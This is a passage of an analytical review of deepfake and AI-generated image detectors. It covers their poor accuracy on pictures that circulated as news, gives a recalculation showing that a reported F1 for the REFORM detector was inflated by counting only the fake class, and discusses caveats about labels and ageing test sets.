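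To see whether more realistic training data would help, the team trained the public detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, but the picture detectors barely improved. UFD stayed at 0.56 and now flagged everything, and DistilDIRE rose from 0.52 to 0.56. For NPR, the paper's main table gives 0.73 and its supplement 0.55. The lower figure fits better with the 4.5% average improvement reported in the text for pictures.

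Chandra and colleagues blame the small amount of data, since only about 1,200 pictures were available for this training. They also suggest that commercial detectors are ahead mainly because of their training sets. That is plausible for video and audio, where the retrained public detectors came close to the commercial ones. The picture results neither support nor refute it, because 1,200 examples may have been too few to learn from.

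The video results are more informative about edits outside the face. Public video detectors were 17% less accurate on videos with altered objects, places or bodies than on other videos, and this gap grew to 35% after further training, while the gap for videos in which only some of the faces were fake shrank from 31% to 17%. These results are indirect evidence that replaced backgrounds are hard for detectors built around faces. Retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate on still pictures with overlaid text, which many circulating pictures have.

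### Political pictures and social media

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on political fakes, most of them from the United States. They took 232 pictures and 173 videos from a database of incidents on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The genuine pictures include some that people had wrongly called deepfakes. The best detector from a university or government had an AUC of 0.75 on the pictures. Paid tools generally did better than free ones but also had trouble.

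About 87% of the pictures were only 720p or 480p. Lin and colleagues compared the frequencies in these pictures with those in research datasets and found clear differences in both the genuine pictures and the fakes. Unfamiliar forging tools may therefore explain only part of the detectors' poor results, and repeated compression and resizing may explain some of the rest.

Better data preparation can help detectors with ordinary social media pictures. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) tested changes to detectors' training data, networks and preprocessing on 10,000 real and generated pictures from four platforms. It reports an average AUC improvement of 26.87% across four types of detector. But the generated pictures came from accounts and communities that openly share such work, so their makers may not have meant them to pass as news.

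For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures that had circulated as photographic evidence. Automated searches followed news events and false claims, and people then checked the evidence for each picture, such as a published investigation or an admission by its creator. The researchers did not use detectors to choose the pictures, which would have favoured fakes that are easy to detect. Their collection contains 600 generated or edited pictures and 638 genuine photographs on similar subjects. Some of the 600 were disclosed as AI images, for example those from advertising campaigns.

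The table shows average results for three groups of detectors, and for the best single one. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Group | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Six multimodal models trained to detect forgeries | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| Eight general multimodal models | 52% | 6% | 73% |
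| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model | 60% | 2% | 79% |

All ten visual detectors did worse on this collection than their average on eight other benchmarks. The share of fakes they caught fell by 21 to 70 percentage points, and their AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.45. PE-518, which was trained partly on social media pictures, averaged 95% balanced accuracy on the other benchmarks but caught only 23% of the fakes in this collection.

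The two best visual detectors come from studies of matched training pictures described earlier, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* and the one by Chen and colleagues. They reached balanced accuracies of 67% and 65%. This is some support for training on matched pictures, although the ten detectors also use different networks. Both still missed more than 60% of the fakes, and the best version of the first had scored 96% in its developers' own tests.

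### Local edits, and what a model already knows

Yu and colleagues could find the original photograph for only 20 of the 600 fakes. One of these 20 fakes had two parked vehicles edited out and was submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. With both versions, researchers can check whether a detector flags the fake and accepts the original. Most detectors missed some of the local edits even when they correctly accepted the original. Twenty pairs are too few for a reliable error rate, but they are a fairer test of whether a detector recognizes editing than unrelated pictures are.

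*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found a similar weakness in a public detector, which did better on 100 wholly generated pictures than on 100 photographs that AI had partly edited. The two groups came from different research collections, so partial editing may not be the only reason for the difference.

General models can use information that visual detectors lack. One picture showed the Hollywood sign burning in a wildfire. Kimi K3 flagged it partly because the sign had in fact survived, while GPT-5.6 accepted it because the light and terrain looked right. Models can also recognise a fake that has already circulated. This helps when an old fake reappears, but these scores may therefore overstate how well a model would judge a new one.

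Text around a picture also helps Gemini and GPT-5.6 catch fakes. Yu and colleagues tested 126 fakes both as found, often in screenshots of posts, and cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered the share that Gemini caught from 78% to 60%, and GPT-5.6's share from 62% to 34%. A caption or watermark had probably given some of the fakes away. Most visual detectors improved with cropping, and one, AIDE, rose from 12% to 35%. The main scores in the table use the cropped versions.

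The test may also understate what general models can do, because the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible and set it to low for three models. The models received only the picture, with no news report to compare it with. Even with Gemini's low rate of false alarms, about 7 in 10 of its warnings would be wrong in a newsroom where 1 picture in 100 is fake.

### REFORM on MMFakeBench

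Wang and colleagues trained REFORM, their detector that also writes explanations, on synthetic forgeries of news pictures and captions. They tested it on MMFakeBench without further training and report an F1 of 0.749, far above the scores of the general models they list. They present this as evidence that learning to reason helps a small detector recognise unfamiliar forgeries.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, assembled 11,000 pairs of pictures and texts:

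- 30% are genuine.
- 30% have a false text, with a picture chosen or generated to support it.
- 10% have a true text and a false picture.
- 30% have a mismatched picture and text, either because the two belong to different stories or because software edited one of them.

In the benchmark, 70% of the pairs are fake, but only 10% fall into the class for false pictures. Half of those pictures are Photoshop edits that Reddit users made for a contest forum, and the other half come from the image generator Midjourney. Other pairs come from DGM4, NewsCLIPpings and VisualNews. The benchmark therefore mainly tests REFORM on other researchers' forgeries, and some of the underlying news photographs come from the same collection that REFORM trained on.

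Wang and colleagues do not say how they calculated the F1, but it can be inferred from their other figures. On the 1,000 validation pairs, they report a precision of 74.5%, a recall of 75.4% and an accuracy of 64.7%. If precision and recall refer only to the fake class, REFORM caught 0.754 × 700 ≈ 528 of the 700 fake pairs. It would then have flagged 528/0.745 ≈ 709 pairs in total, 181 of them wrongly.

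| | Flagged | Judged genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pairs | 528 | 172 | 700 |
| Genuine pairs | 181 | 119 | 300 |

The accuracy is then (528 + 119)/1,000 = 64.7%, which matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the published accuracy of 63.7% on the 10,000 test pairs. The recall of 75.4% cannot be an average over both classes, because REFORM would then have had to recognise about 102% of the genuine pairs for its accuracy to be 64.7%.

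The F1 of 0.749 is therefore the score for fakes alone. For genuine pairs, precision is 119/291 = 0.41 and recall is 119/300 = 0.40, so F1 is 0.403. The average F1 over the two classes is (0.749 + 0.403)/2 ≈ 0.58.

A program that labelled every pair fake would score higher than REFORM on both published measures. It would be 70% accurate. Its precision for fakes would be 0.7 and its recall 1, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.7 × 1/(0.7 + 1) = 0.82. Its F1 for genuine pairs would be 0, so its average F1 would be 0.41. Liu and colleagues report these values, 70.0% accuracy and an F1 of 0.412, for two small models. This shows that the F1 scores of the general models are averages over both classes, and that Wang and colleagues compared them with a different kind of F1.

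The validation scores in the next table can be compared with each other. MMD-Agent, which consults Wikipedia, has a model check the text, then the picture, then whether the two match.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1, average of both classes |
|---|---|---|
| REFORM | 64.7% | about 0.58 |
| Always "fake" | 70.0% | 0.41 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B with MMD-Agent | 71.4% | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B with MMD-Agent | 75.1% | 0.67 |
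| GPT-4V with MMD-Agent | 76.8% | 0.74 |

REFORM still has a higher average F1 than the 7-to-13-billion-parameter models Wang and colleagues compare it with, though its lead over the best of them shrinks from 23 points to about 6. That is a respectable result for a network of under 0.4 billion parameters, but their comparison leaves out the last two models in the table, both of which did much better. REFORM also wrongly flagged 60% of the genuine pairs, so it would be of little use to a picture desk.

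HAMMER shows how much a detector can gain from even a few examples of the new material, and what it can lose. After training on DGM4, it scored 0.44 on MMFakeBench, little better than calling everything fake. Liu and colleagues then trained it on 10, 100 or 1,000 examples from the benchmark:

| Examples from MMFakeBench | Score on MMFakeBench | Score on DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
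| 100 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

HAMMER performed much worse on DGM4 as it adapted. Anyone updating a detector with new forgeries would need to keep testing it on the old ones, and probably keep some of the old ones in the training set.

### Human-made and machine-made fakes

Li and colleagues trained a detector called UMFDet on OmniFake's mixture of misleading Reddit posts and machine-made forgeries. The detector sends each pair of picture and text to one of three small networks, which specialise in genuine pairs, human-made fakes and machine-made forgeries. Training pushes the embeddings of picture and text together for genuine pairs and apart for human-made fakes, because people often make fakes by reusing an unrelated picture.

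The table compares its F1 scores with those of HAMMER, which also trained on OmniFake.

| Class | UMFDet | HAMMER |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Human-made | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Altered picture | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Altered text | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Both altered | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Simple average | 0.78 | 0.71 |

UMFDet's advantage over HAMMER is largest for text and human-made fakes, but UMFDet does slightly worse on altered pictures. Li and colleagues report a higher average for UMFDet, 0.82, which probably gives more weight to the larger classes. HAMMER's published average is a simple average, so their comparison exaggerates the difference between the two detectors.

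The high score for human-made fakes may be partly due to their source. All of them are Reddit posts, while some of the genuine pairs come from newspapers, so a detector could rule out a human-made fake whenever a pair looks like professional news.

UMFDet did much worse on other datasets. Its accuracy on DGM4 was 83.1% in an ordinary test, presumably after training on DGM4, but 53.2% after training on OmniFake alone. The drop is striking because the two datasets share face-editing programs and a source of news photographs. Always answering "altered" on DGM4 would have scored about 66%, although UMFDet may have lost points whenever it called a machine-made forgery human-made. On FineFake, a dataset of human-made false news, UMFDet was 53.6% accurate.

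Li and colleagues also collected 100 current news items. UMFDet got 52 right and HAMMER 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small test. UMFDet's results on MMFakeBench are hard to use because the same figures appear in two different comparisons, one of real-or-fake scores and one of scores for several classes.

None of these experiments trains UMFDet on only human-made or only machine-made fakes and then tests it on the other kind. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues ran HAMMER, which had been trained on the machine-made forgeries in DGM4, on Fakeddit, the Reddit collection that supplied OmniFake's human-made fakes. HAMMER's F1 was 0.53, roughly what guessing would give if half the posts were genuine. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 0.71 without any special training. To compare transfer directly in both directions, researchers could split OmniFake's training set by whether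 people or machines made the fakes and train the same network on each part.

### Labels, originals and old pictures

Collected forgeries have less certain labels than synthetic ones. In their main rules, Chandra and colleagues label a photograph with an altered sign "unknown" unless there is evidence of AI, but in their instructions for reverse image searches, they label such a picture fake. A forgery with no visible flaws, no known original and no fact-check would usually be labelled "unknown" and drop out of the test. Yu and colleagues require a documented source for every fake, which makes their labels more reliable but gives their collection the same bias as the surveys of fact-checks, because it leaves out forgeries that nobody has exposed.

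Tests on circulating pictures mostly score whether a detector judges the whole picture correctly, not whether it locates the edit, partly because the originals are often missing. A detector may therefore get credit even if it flags a forgery for the wrong reason, such as heavy compression.

Test results depend on the genuine pictures as well as the fakes. Visitors to TrueMedia.org submitted pictures they had doubts about, so the genuine ones may set off more false alarms than ordinary news photographs would. Yu and colleagues chose credited photographs as their genuine pictures. None of these needed cropping, but 126 of the fakes did, so the test does not measure how often a detector would flag a screenshot of a genuine post. Researchers could separate the effects of forging and sharing by posting their own forgeries and the untouched originals on the same platforms, then downloading and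 testing the copies.

Test sets also age quickly. Most of the fake pictures in Lin and colleagues' test date from 2023 and 2024, before the current instruction-following editors. Chandra and colleagues restrict access to their collection so that forgers cannot use it to evade detectors, but they plan to relax the rules in May 2027 because they expect AI to have advanced far beyond these examples by then. Yu and colleagues can keep adding new cases with their automated searches, but they can compare a detector's scores from different months only if they also retest it on a fixed set of older pictures.
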